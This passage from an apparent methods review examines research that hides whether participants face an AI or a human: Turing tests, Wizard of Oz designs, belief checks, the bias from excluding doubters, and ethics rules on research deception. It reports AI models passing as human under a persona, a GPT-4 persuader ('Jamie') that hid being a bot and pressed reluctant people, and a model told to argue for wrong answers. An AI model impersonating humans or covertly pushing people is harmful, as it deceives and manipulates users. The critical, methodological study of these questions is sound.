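Concealment can succeed even when people are looking for an AI. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 five-minute tests for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges decided that it, rather than the real person, was the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Without the persona, they picked it only 36% of the time.

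The judges had to name one of two partners as the human, and some may have found both suspicious, so the 73% does not measure how many people would take the model for a human if they met it alone. The difference between 73% and 36% is more useful here because it shows how much concealment depends on the way researchers set up a model.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 participants into teams of three to write a story, discuss an ethical dilemma or rank items for survival. Some teams included one or two AI agents as ordinary members, without warning participants about the AI. Afterwards, participants judged 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates to be AI, which is no better than chance. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

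Participants failed to spot the AI agents, although a computer could tell them from the humans very accurately by their conversational behaviour. People relied on impressions of speed, fluency and whether someone seemed to follow a script, which had little to do with who was an AI. They may learn to use better clues in time. They also trusted the AI agents slightly less than the humans, at 5.22 against 5.47 on a seven-point scale, so people can react differently to a machine even when they don't detect it.

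| | What participants believed beforehand | What the researchers asked | Share who identified the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | One of two partners was an AI | Which is the human? | 27% with a persona, 64% without |
| Yan and colleagues | They had two teammates | Human, AI or not sure? | 32% |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4 | They had "an advisor" | Human or AI model? | 94% |
| Gressel and colleagues | Both partners were people | Which was the AI? (after revealing that one was) | 91% |

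These results do not support a general claim that people can or can't recognise an AI. The participants in Experiment 4 probably did so well because an adviser that explains physics at length and at speed resembles the chatbots they already use more closely than a teammate in a group chat does. This is a guess, because no study in the table varied the role while keeping the model the same. A researcher who wants to claim that participants were blinded has to check it for the particular model, task and audience.

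### How to ask what participants believed

A belief check is a question about who or what participants think they dealt with. If researchers ask it after the first of five conversations, they tell participants that the adviser might be an AI, and participants then watch for signs of one in the next four. Yan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people assume they are talking to a human until something makes them suspicious. The question itself can make them suspicious.

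If researchers wait until the end to ask, participants may report a belief they formed only when they read the question. Earlier questions can also influence their answers. In Experiment 4, participants first rated how likely it was that someone had instructed the adviser to argue for a wrong answer. In the teamwork study, participants first rated how human each teammate seemed. Either question could make participants wonder about something that had not occurred to them.

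One remedy is to ask only a random fifth of participants early on and everyone at the end. If the people asked early go on to behave like the rest, the early question did little harm, and their answers are a better record of what people believed at the time. Researchers should also allow "not sure", which participants in the teamwork study chose for 16% of their judgements. Experiment 4 forced a choice, so only its confidence ratings can separate guesses from firm beliefs.

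A study also needs to ask what participants believe their partner is separately from what they remember being told. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, asked both questions of 1,060 participants who had chatted with an AI agent that was openly described as one. When asked how the researchers had introduced their partner, 89% correctly remembered an AI agent. When asked what they thought the partner really was, 90% said an AI, 8% could not tell and 2% said a human. The totals are similar, but at least eight people judged their partner to be an AI without remembering that they had been told so.

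Clinical trials have a long history with this problem, because patients often guess whether they are taking a drug or a placebo. Trial researchers commonly ask patients for their guess and calculate a blinding index for each group. A widely used version, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, is

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone asked

Answers of "don't know" count only in the bottom line. An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, 0 is what random guessing would produce, and −1 means that everyone guessed wrong. Applied to the two studies that asked about single partners, it gives:

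| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Yan and colleagues | −0.21 | 0.28 |

Concealment worked in the teamwork study. People tended to guess "human" whoever they were judging, so the two figures have opposite signs and similar sizes. In Experiment 4, people with a human adviser split almost evenly between guessing human and AI, while nearly everyone with GPT-5 knew it was an AI. A single average over both groups would have hidden this difference.

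In drug trials, a high index can mean that the drug works rather than that the blinding failed, because patients who feel better tend to guess that they got the drug. This is partly why the 2010 version of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, dropped the item on testing whether blinding had worked. An AI that gives unusually good advice creates the same problem, since participants may guess that it is an AI because the advice was good.

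### Disguising the AI

Researchers who expect participants to recognise an AI can make it write more like a person, but this changes the AI they are testing. The features that reveal that a model is an AI may also make it useful or persuasive. If Jones and colleagues had limited GPT-5's messages to 56 characters, the length of a typical human message, more people might have taken it for a human, but it would have had little room to explain anything. Their comparison of hints and conversations suggests how much the room to explain could matter.

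Ballot and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's messages to sound human under both labels. This kept the comparison between the labels fair, but it made the messages less polite, so neither group met the chatbot as a company would normally release it. A fair comparison of labels can therefore still give a poor estimate of how much a real product would persuade people.

Researchers can instead make the human side more like the machine, for example by giving human advisers reference material and more time to write. This leaves the AI unchanged and often makes the comparison more interesting, since few people choose between ChatGPT and a stranger's rushed answer.

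### Dropping the doubters

Another common response is to remove participants who saw through the deception, since someone who did not believe the human label can't show how people respond to a human. But random assignment makes two groups comparable only if the researchers keep everyone or remove the same kinds of people from both.

In a hypothetical study, 200 people chat with the same AI, half under a human label and half under an AI label. Each group contains 70 trusting people, who change their view by 10 points, and 30 wary people, who change it by 2. The label doesn't affect how much anyone changes their view. The researchers drop the wary people in the human-label group, who say they suspected an AI, but keep those in the AI-label group, who have nothing to doubt because their label is true.

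| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 70 trusting people | 10 points | 10 points |
| 30 wary people | 2 points | 2 points |
| Average of everyone | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |
| Average after dropping doubters | 10 points | 7.6 points |

The researchers would report that the human label makes an AI about a third more persuasive, when the label has no effect. They can't fix this by also dropping wary people from the AI-label group, because nothing in that group's answers identifies them. The opposite bias is also possible. If the doubters are the most attentive readers, and attentive readers respond most to good evidence, dropping them will make the human label look less effective than it is.

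The 87 doubters whom Ballot and colleagues removed all came from the human-label group and made up about a third of it. The researchers compared the doubters with the rest on age, education, initial belief and gender, and found a difference only in gender, which did not explain the result. But the wary and trusting people in the example could also match in age and education, so this comparison could miss a difference in wariness.

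Excluding the 87 doubters from the human-label group could easily have exaggerated the effect, but it probably didn't create all of it. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points among the 182 people who remained in that group and by 7 points under the AI label, a gap of 6 points. If the doubters' belief had also fallen by 7 points, the average fall for the full human-label group would have been 11 points, and the gap would shrink to 4. If their belief had not changed at all, the gap would be less than 2 points, too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero. The gap would disappear completely only if the doubters had become about 5 points more confident in the theory.

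### Keeping everyone in the analysis

The standard solution in clinical trials is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they took the treatment. In a label experiment, this means comparing everyone who received the human label with everyone who received the AI label, including people who did not believe their label. In the invented study, this gives the correct answer of zero.

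The result is the effect of giving people a label, which is smaller than the effect of believing it if some people are not convinced. Suppose that believing a partner is human adds 6 points of persuasion, and that 70% of the human-label group believe it. The difference between the full groups will be 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points. If nobody in the AI-label group thinks the partner is human, researchers can recover the effect on believers by dividing the difference by the share who believed:

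4.2 / 0.7 = 6 points

This avoids the bias from dropping doubters because it uses each full group's average, but it assumes that the label has no effect on anyone who doesn't believe it.

A small experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and two colleagues casts doubt on that assumption. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 adults chatted with two identical chatbots about subjects such as their health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected both were chatbots. They did not rate Sam as significantly more trustworthy, and they found D12 slightly friendlier.

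Laban concludes that the introduction itself changed how people behaved, rather than any belief that Sam was human. This may be right, since people often respond politely to a name and a greeting out of habit. But participants who suspected Sam was a machine may not have been sure, and someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Sam is a real person has some reason to give fuller answers. The few who did believe Sam was human may also have raised the average. And because everyone met both versions, participants could have noticed the difference, guessed what the researchers were looking for and played along.

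If habit or lingering uncertainty explains the result, sorting participants into those who believed the label and those who didn't would misjudge its effect. Dividing the difference between the full groups by the share of believers gives too large an estimate if a human name also changes the behaviour of people who doubt it. For example, if the human label adds 6 points among the 70% who believe it and 2 points among the 30% who don't, the difference between the full groups is 4.8 points. Dividing that by 0.7 gives 6.9, which is more than the label added even among believers. The difference between the full groups is safer to report, along with the share of each group that believed its label.

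## Do people treat a hidden human operator as they would treat a real AI?

Most people who chatted with "Sam" suspected that he was a machine. A Wizard of Oz study instead requires participants to mistake a person for a machine. Researchers who use this design to learn about a future AI, or who use people as stand-ins for AI debaters, also assume that the person behaves much as the finished system would. A belief check can test whether participants thought they were using a machine, but not whether the operator imitated the real system well.

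### An AI teammate on a video call

Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Vero*, describe a Wizard of Oz method that needs little more than Zoom. Teams of two or three people thought up uses for a common object and ranked 15 items by their value for survival on the moon. "Vero", a supposed AI, joined each team. The sessions ran as follows:

1. Participants watched a video that introduced Vero as a state-of-the-art AI. It showed Google's Duplex, a phone assistant that sounds human, booking a haircut, and explained that nobody had heard of Vero because the project was classified.
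2. The operator joined the call with the camera covered. Five animated backgrounds let the operator show Vero idling, listening, speaking, asking for a turn or waving.
3. The operator spoke aloud, choosing from a script of prepared statements. If no statement fitted, Vero could say "That is not in my database" or ask for a second to think.
4. At the end, participants chose whether Vero was most likely a technology, a human or something else, and explained why.
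5. A researcher revealed the deception and answered questions.

The operators used their own voices. Hohenstein, Larson and colleagues explain in the 2022 conference version of *Vero* that the team had tried voice changers and computer speech, but these made the conversations slow and unnatural. There were 23 operators, and some were not native English speakers, so the team claimed in the video that Vero had several voices and accents.

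Of the 168 participants, 92% chose "a technology". That is a high rate given that Vero had an ordinary human voice, and a good cover story probably explains much of it. But the researchers had called Vero an "AI teammate" in the video and in every survey, and the question had no option for people who weren't sure.

Schecter and colleagues conclude that the method works regardless of people's attitudes to technology. The evidence for this is weak, because only 14 people thought Vero was human. According to Hohenstein and colleagues, the 14 included 8 of the 61 participants readiest to adopt new technology (13%) and 6 of the other 105 (6%). This difference could be due to chance, but a study with so few doubters could easily miss a real difference.

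When participants explained why they believed in Vero, almost a quarter said it resembled something they knew, such as Siri, Google or Alexa. Others mentioned canned or incorrect answers, limited knowledge and delays. The script's weaknesses therefore helped convince people, but they believed in a more limited machine than the fluent one in the video. Some treated it accordingly. Operators most often reported polite treatment, but some said their teams had ignored or insulted them.

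These reactions may be a fair guide to how a team would treat a scripted assistant, but they are a much weaker one for a current voice model, which could discuss survival on the moon in detail.

A plain statement can be much less convincing than Vero's video. In an experiment by Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, 29 adults each teamed up with a robot to play Connect 4 against a computer. A hidden operator controlled the robot and passed on moves that a game-playing program had chosen. The robot told some participants, truthfully, that a human was controlling it. It told others that it was fully autonomous, and it told the rest nothing. Afterwards, they rated how autonomous they thought it was:

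| What the robot told them | Thought it was autonomous | Thought a human controlled it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was fully autonomous | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A human was controlling it | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The robot's statement had little visible effect on what people believed, but it did seem to affect their answers. When the robot asked them to prove they were human, people who had heard it was autonomous gave fuller answers than people who had heard about the operator. This difference may be due to chance, because each group had only about ten people and the study ran several tests. Nasir and colleagues also found no significant difference in how people rated the robot, and suggest that some studies may not need to hide the operator. That may be true, but an experiment this small would have missed all but very large differences.

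### What the operator can see and hear

Even when participants believe the story, their view of the "AI" depends on the operator's equipment. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, had 25 people discuss three ethical dilemmas with Furhat, a robotic head with a projected face. Five newly trained operators, all with some experience of performing, each served five of these people. For each dilemma, the operator used a different interface:

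- With the restricted interface, the operator watched a video of the participant, read an automatic transcript of their speech and pressed buttons to make the robot say prepared sentences in a computer voice.
- The unrestricted interface had the same buttons and the same kind of voice, but the operator could also hear the participant.
- With the virtual reality (VR) interface, the operator wore a headset, saw through a camera on the robot's head and spoke freely. The robot reproduced the operator's voice, gaze and facial expressions.

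| | Restricted | Unrestricted | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the robot's reply | 6.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Changes of speaker in which the robot interrupted | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Time the participant spent talking | 93 seconds | 106 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average rating of the robot's intelligence | 3.16 | 3.61 | 3.95 |

The comparison between the restricted and unrestricted interfaces is the most useful, because the operators chose from the same sentences in both. When the operators could hear, the robot replied four seconds sooner and its intelligence rating rose by 0.45 points. A researcher who had used only one interface would have reported the resulting rating as people's opinion of the robot, although much of it was a reaction to how quickly the operator could find the right button.

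Miniota and colleagues recommend more use of VR because it better represents the robots of the future, but it also makes the operator harder to hide. At the end of the study, 42% of participants suspected that a human had controlled the robot in the VR conversation, and about half of these mentioned its voice. Vero's operators also used natural voices, but far fewer people suspected them. One likely reason is that Vero's video had prepared participants for a human-sounding voice. Furhat's participants had no such warning and could compare the natural voice with two computer voices. Miniota and colleagues also asked them directly whether a human could have controlled any of the systems, which probably encouraged suspicion.

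The two assumptions behind the design can therefore conflict. An operator with every advantage may imitate a very capable AI well but sound too human to pass for one. Buttons and transcripts make the deception easier, but participants then deal with a slow and clumsy machine.

### One robot, with and without an operator

The most direct test is to compare a hidden operator with a working autonomous version of the same system, while telling all participants that the system is autonomous. In the earlier notation, the difference between Y(H,m) and Y(M,m) is B + I, the error in a Wizard of Oz forecast.

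Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, using ERICA, a humanlike Japanese robot. In some sessions ERICA listened while people talked about subjects such as food or travel, and in others it gave them a practice job interview. The researchers split people's speech wherever they paused for at least a fifth of a second, then compared 138 sessions with an operator and 144 without.

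| People's speech | Listening, autonomous | Listening, operator | Interview, autonomous | Interview, operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per segment | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| Characters per second | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Segments with fillers such as "um" | 27% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Segments with laughter | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

People talked faster and laughed more with the operator in both settings. But the operator was associated with slightly longer segments and more fillers in the listening sessions, and with shorter segments and fewer fillers in the interviews. If these differences are real, researchers can't use a standard correction to make forecasts from Wizard of Oz results, because the correction for one task would adjust results in the wrong direction for another.

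The sessions differed in other ways too. The operators spoke through the robot in their own voices, while the autonomous ERICA had a synthetic one. The sessions took place over several years, and some were held when people wanted to talk about the COVID-19 pandemic. The statistical tests treated thousands of segments as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

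Elmers and colleagues also trained models to predict from a single segment whether the person was talking to an operator. The best model was right 69% of the time for interviews, compared with 51% for always giving the same answer. For the listening sessions, the figures were 71% and 64%. A single segment therefore reveals little, although the differences add up over a whole conversation.

Nasir and colleagues report that Tozadore and colleagues (2017) ran a similar comparison with children. One group met an autonomous robot, and the other met a robot controlled by a hidden operator. When the children in the second group learned about the operator, they rated the robot as less intelligent than they had when they thought it was acting on its own.

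Researchers often have no autonomous system to compare with the hidden operator. Engwall, Lopes and Cumbal (2022), in *Is a Wizard-of-Oz Required for Robot-Led Conversation Practice?*, note that most earlier work on robots as language partners used an operator, partly because researchers considered speech recognition too unreliable for learners. It is therefore hardest to check whether people treat the operator like a real AI when the technology is too unreliable to run without one.

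### When only the description changes

Describing an assistant as a human or a chatbot can change how people behave, even when the same person operates it either way. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, gave 48 people 20 multiple-choice questions about surviving in the wilderness. Half gave their answers to "Hugo", described as a human researcher, and half to "COCCO", described as a chatbot. An experimenter sent the messages for both, using the same script. On about half the questions, the experimenter challenged the participant's answer, whether right or wrong, and sometimes added a hint.

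| After a challenge | Changed their answer for the "chatbot" | Changed their answer for the human |
|---|---|---|
| All challenges | 63.7% | 31.0% |
| The assistant volunteered a hint | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| No hint | 50.0% | 12.8% |

This estimate of W, the effect of labelling a human as a machine, is very large, at about 33 percentage points. The gap was widest when the assistant challenged participants without giving a hint, so they had no new information and could react only to the challenge.

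COCCO and Hugo differed in more than their labels. COCCO replied in about 2 seconds, while Hugo took about 12 and showed a typing indicator. COCCO's wording was more uniform, and it announced its hints in advance, which Hugo almost never did. These differences made COCCO seem more businesslike and perhaps more certain, and they may account for some of the 33 points.

Participants also wrote longer messages to Hugo than to COCCO, averaging 4.7 words against 2.1, and justified their answers in 75 messages to Hugo and 4 to COCCO. They said goodbye to Hugo 39 times and to COCCO 4 times, but that comparison is unfair because only Hugo said goodbye in a separate message.

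People who thought they were testing a chatbot may have assumed they were supposed to follow its advice. Amiot and colleagues reject this explanation because the people who followed COCCO most thought they had done worst on the questions. But someone can follow advice to be cooperative and still think it is bad. People who knew little about the wilderness might also have changed their answers more often and rightly expected a low score.

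The experiment had no real chatbot, so it can't show how people would react to one. A useful chatbot would challenge wrong answers much more often than right ones. COCCO challenged both, and 9 of its 24 users remarked that it seemed to be manipulating them. Seven of Hugo's users said the same about Hugo.

Researchers can also vary how they describe the machine. Collins, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had human workers play chatbots, and told participants that the "AI" was modelled on a toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate or a trained professional. If the hidden workers behave the same way under every description, any difference in how participants respond comes from what the participants expected. A placebo study goes further and gives people a supposed AI aid that does nothing. If they do better than people without the aid, the improvement must come from believing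 they had help.

What people are told about a machine's motives also affects how they respond to it, even when no person is hidden and the description is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had about half as much influence on people who knew its aim as on people who didn't. A Wizard of Oz study therefore tests the cover story as well as the operator. If Vero's video had described a basic assistant instead of a classified breakthrough, teams might have treated the same operators differently.

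### Scripting the AI's mistakes

Researchers who simulate an AI write or record its output in advance, so they don't need to worry about an operator's speed or mood. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whose work Collins discusses, studied whether making people think more slowly would increase their engagement with an AI's explanations. They gave participants scripted meal advice that was right 75% of the time.

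A script lets researchers show every participant the same mistakes. If people using one version of the interface accept fewer of them, the researchers know that this isn't because the AI made fewer or more obvious mistakes for that group. A real model might give each person a different answer, or make no mistakes during the session.

The drawback is that two AIs with the same accuracy can be wrong about different things. Suppose participants answer 100 questions, 60 easy and 40 hard. They notice 80% of the AI's mistakes on easy questions but only 20% on hard ones. A scripted AI spreads its 25 mistakes evenly, while a real model with the same accuracy makes most of its mistakes on hard questions:

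| | Mistakes on easy questions | Mistakes on hard questions | Mistakes people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted AI | 15, of which people notice 12 | 10, of which people notice 2 | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Real model | 5, of which people notice 4 | 20, of which people notice 4 | 17 of 25 (68%) |

The people and the AI's accuracy are the same in both rows, but over-reliance is much higher with the real model. If the model instead failed mostly on questions that people find easy, the script would make over-reliance look higher than it is.

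Comparing two interfaces is safer than reporting a single level of trust or reliance, because both groups see the same mistakes, but the comparison can still mislead. For example, asking people to stop and think may help them notice mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. If the scripted AI makes more of its mistakes on easy questions than the real model does, this request would look more useful with the scripted AI than with the real model.

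Scripts also leave out how a real model presents its mistakes. A language model can generate equally fluent arguments for wrong and right answers, and it can respond to a user's objections, which a fixed script can't do. A researcher who writes a wrong answer also knows it is wrong, which may affect how confident or detailed it sounds.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 participants about 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. A second group first heard the answer of an "AI" with a robotic voice, which was really a person secretly playing recordings. A third group heard the "AI" give an answer with a sentence or two of reasons. The fourth group was on a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. On 12 of the dilemmas, the "AI" or the actors gave an answer that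 most people would consider wrong.

On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the actors. The paper explains this index poorly, but interviews with some participants also suggest that the AI was more persuasive when it gave reasons. Several people who had heard no reasons dismissed the AI as soulless or not yet properly trained, while some who had heard reasons thought it knew a lot about ethics.

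These interviews suggest that at least some participants believed the AI was real, although the researchers report no systematic belief check. They also show how people can explain away strange answers from a machine. An AI that keeps choosing what most people consider the wrong answer may seem broken, so the low conformity seen when no reasons were given may not apply to a chatbot that usually gives conventional moral advice.

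Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons can influence people about as much as a human majority can. But the six human actors gave no reasons, and a single person who gave the AI's reasons might have been just as influential. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that the AI was more persuasive when it gave reasons.

The participants also wrote their answers privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. People seem to have agreed with the actors aloud to avoid standing out, and to have felt no need to do this for a recording. These results don't show whether people would feel such pressure from a real AI that remembered their answers or argued back.

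### Is there still a good reason to fake an AI?

Collins argues that much of this literature may not describe how people deal with real AI. The findings carry over only if participants believed they were dealing with an AI and the substitute produced the same behaviour as a real AI would, and he says researchers rarely test either condition. People who doubt that an AI wrote the advice may be more or less willing to follow it, so researchers lose some of the control they were trying to gain.

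He also thinks the technical excuse has weakened, because large language models make it much easier to build a working AI for an experiment. Some researchers built one even before ChatGPT. He praises Lai and colleagues (2022), who trained a real model to classify hate speech and highlight the words behind its decisions.

Using a real model can also cause problems, some of which Collins acknowledges. Economists often use statistical models that predict, for example, how well students will do. These usually beat people by so much that it is best to leave the decision to the model, so there is little collaboration to study. Language models are more flexible but harder for researchers to control. Collins adds that many experiments with ChatGPT are out of date by the time they are published.

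Simulation is easiest to defend when the mistakes that matter are rare. Suppose a medical assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in every 500 answers, and researchers want each participant to see four of them. With the real assistant, each participant would need to read about 2,000 answers. Researchers can script the mistakes instead, but they have to make them more common than they really are, and people who see a mistake every few minutes may become much more careful than real users.

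Simulation also still makes sense for systems that nobody can build yet, but Collins is right that convenience no longer justifies it. Researchers who want to know how people use today's chatbots can have participants use a real one, and should have a specific reason for writing the answers themselves instead.

### Language models as operators

Researchers have begun to use language models in the role of the wizard. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, the operators were human, but ChatGPT had drafted most of the sentences their buttons triggered, and Google's Gemini had suggested the robot's facial expressions. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) replaced the human operator with GPT-4 to explore how people might react to a specialised chatbot for promoting causes such as electric cars, without building it first.

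The researchers first ran 131 conversations in which GPT-4 played both the wizard and the participant, to check that it was safe to use with people. GPT-4 was almost never offensive, but it repeated itself more as the conversations went on. Then 56 people who did not own an electric car chatted with "Jamie", who was really GPT-4 and tried to persuade them to get one. On average, they rated the quality of the conversation 4.42 out of 5.

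GPT-4 repeated itself less with people than with a copy of itself, so the tests with simulated participants had overstated that problem. But the conversations with people exposed faults that the automatic checks had missed. Jamie kept pressing people who were clearly reluctant. It sometimes assumed that people could charge a car at home overnight, and it showed little sympathy when they said they couldn't afford one.

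An automatic operator doesn't get tired, and researchers can use it to run hundreds of conversations at once with the same instructions. It also removes the human common sense that lets operators outperform the simple machine they are imitating. But Jamie's pushiness is evidence about GPT-4 with a particular set of instructions, and a chatbot trained specially for the job might not share it. Fang and colleagues say they use the model to draw out people's reactions and don't intend it to become the finished product.

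The experiment also shows how changing the operator can change the design. Jamie did not disclose that it was a bot, so participants were dealing with a hidden AI, as in a blinded-agent study, rather than a hidden human. Many guessed it was a bot because it typed faster than a person could. The results are closer to Y(M,n), the response to a machine under a neutral name, than to Y(H,m) or the response to an openly labelled chatbot.

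If researchers tell people that they are talking to an AI, and the model is close to the planned product, the researchers have a prototype and no longer need a hidden human operator. Language models therefore remove the problem for text chatbots that researchers can already build. If the planned system would be more capable than GPT-4 or make different mistakes, GPT-4 is a stand-in, and researchers have to check it like any other.

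### What carries over to the finished system

A Wizard of Oz study is most reliable for questions whose answers depend little on how the system will perform, such as which words people use. Kelley collected vocabulary while standing in for his calendar program, and the program could then run on it without him, because the words people need to make an appointment depend mainly on the appointment.

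Problems people have with an interface when a hidden human operates it also tend to appear when a real machine does. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces the method back to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal used people to simulate a self-service kiosk for airline tickets. If customers at such a kiosk can't work out how to ask for a return ticket, they will have the same difficulty when a computer replaces the person inside.

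People's first expectations are also useful, because they form before the system has performed well or badly. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) describes programmers who worked with a supposed virtual assistant. They asked it for help with their code, but some also tested it with small talk, including a question about the weather. Such messages show designers what people think the system might be able to do. These expectations go out of date, however, as Vero's teammates compared it with Siri and Alexa, and people today would probably compare it with ChatGPT.

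The sessions with ERICA suggest that what people ask a hidden operator for carries over to a real AI better than how they speak. According to the 2021 study, most Wizard of Oz experiments have no control group that knows about the operator, because researchers already accept that people talk differently to machines than to humans. The study adds that these differences may shrink as assistants improve, which would make the deception less necessary.

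Whether people rely on an AI at the right times is much harder to forecast. It depends on which questions the AI gets wrong, how confident it sounds and whether users can spot the mistakes. An operator or a script has its own pattern of mistakes, so even if participants learn when to ignore it, they may not learn when to ignore the real system.

Long-term trust is even harder to study, because people base it on months of experience and hidden operators can rarely work for that long. The conversations with Furhat lasted 5 minutes and those with ERICA no more than about 9. If 100 people used a product for 10 minutes a day over 90 days, the operators would need to work for 1,500 hours without being discovered. Trust may change even within one session. Three of COCCO's 24 users remarked that they had followed its advice less as the questions went on, and one of them had trusted it at first.

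## When do research ethics rules allow this deception?

Researchers who want to hide an AI, or a person playing one, usually need approval from an ethics committee. One of the committee's main concerns is informed consent, which means that people know what a study involves before they agree to take part. Their consent isn't fully informed if they don't know who or what they will be talking to. American and Canadian rules still allow some deception in low-risk research, on conditions that many, but not all, of these studies can meet.

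### Agreeing in advance to be misled

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or support (its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). The rule exempts studies of "benign behavioral interventions" from most of its requirements, and many experiments on AI advice could qualify. Participants must be adults who agree to take part, and they may, for example, play an online game or solve puzzles. The activity must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The study must also protect privacy, for example by recording answers without identifying anyone.

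If researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption applies only to authorised deception. The researchers don't have to say what they are hiding, but they must first tell people that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" the study's nature or purposes, and people must agree to take part on those terms.

In recommendations published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2017), an advisory committee explained how it would apply the exemption. It took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. It would exempt a study in which restaurant customers agree to a survey, knowing that researchers will withhold some facts until the end, and some of the customers then get a suggested service charge. It would not exempt a study in which students use a simulated dating app and are rejected by a member of the research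 team posing as a date, because even students who had agreed to some concealment might feel humiliated.

By these standards, Anna's six messages about the distance between two cities would probably qualify if her consent form had warned her. A week of texting with a hidden AI would be too long to qualify.

A study that does not qualify can still go ahead if an institutional review board (IRB), the American name for a research ethics committee, approves it. The board can waive consent altogether, or alter it by letting researchers leave out or change some of the information. It must find that:

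1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver or alteration.
3. If they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
4. The waiver or alteration will not harm participants' rights and welfare.
5. Participants will get further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

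When a board alters consent rather than waiving it, researchers must still give people the information that "a reasonable person would want to have" in deciding whether to take part. Few people would refuse a geography quiz because the adviser was a machine, but someone about to describe a parent's death might well want to know whether a person will read it. Oddly, a full waiver can remove this requirement, though the board would still have to find that the waiver did not harm participants' rights.

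### What psychologists and Canadian researchers must do

The American Psychological Association's (APA) current ethics code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), binds its members regardless of who funds their research. The APA is revising the code, and the programme for its August 2026 convention, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still refers to a draft. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reproduces the current standard on deception, Standard 8.07, in its advice to researchers.

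Canada's main policy is the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, short for Tri-Council Policy Statement. Articles 3.7A and 3.7B cover changes to consent and the debriefing that should follow. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Common Rule, waiver or alteration | APA standard 8.07 | TCPS 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Minimal | No deception about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress | Minimal |
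| Need for deception | Research not practicable without it | Significant value, and no feasible alternative without deception | Research impossible or impracticable without it |
| Telling participants afterwards | Whenever appropriate | As early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection | Whenever possible, practicable and appropriate |
| Letting them withdraw their data | Not among the five conditions | Required | Whenever possible, practicable and appropriate |

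The Canadian policy requires researchers to use a design with fuller disclosure if it would achieve the aims of the research. In the policy, "impracticable" means a hardship that jeopardises the research, not an inconvenience. A team would struggle to meet that test if it scripted an AI's answers only because a working model would take another month to set up.

The policy also does not count some forms of blinding as deception. In a clinical trial, patients may not know whether they are getting the drug, but if they know the odds, the trial does not alter consent. By the same reasoning, researchers could tell participants that they have an even chance of getting a human or an AI adviser, without telling them which they got.

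### A neutral label, a false human and a hidden operator

Calling an AI "an advisor" is usually easy to justify. The label is not false and the risk in a quiz is small, although Oregon State counts withholding information as a type of deception. Jones and colleagues warned in their consent form that the study involved some deception, which is close to the advance agreement that the American exemption requires.

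The label was arguably the smaller problem in their study, because they also instructed the model to argue for wrong answers. The APA's standard on debriefing, 8.08, requires researchers to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know about. Without a debriefing, participants in the groups that never saw the correct answers could have left believing what the model told them about the smoothness of the Earth.

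Having an AI claim to be human is harder to justify, because it tells participants something false that they may care about. Oregon State University advises researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. When people in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues could choose, they asked for a human's reply about 60% of the time. A committee therefore can't assume that participants wouldn't mind an AI, though this result doesn't show that they would have refused to join a study with one.

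The subject of the conversation matters too. A false human label on an argument about paying student athletes probably does little harm. But people wrote more about subjects such as their health to "Sam", the chatbot labelled as human, than to the version openly labelled as a chatbot. If a false label leads people to reveal more, the researchers have obtained some of their data through deception, and participants have a particularly strong claim to withdraw it.

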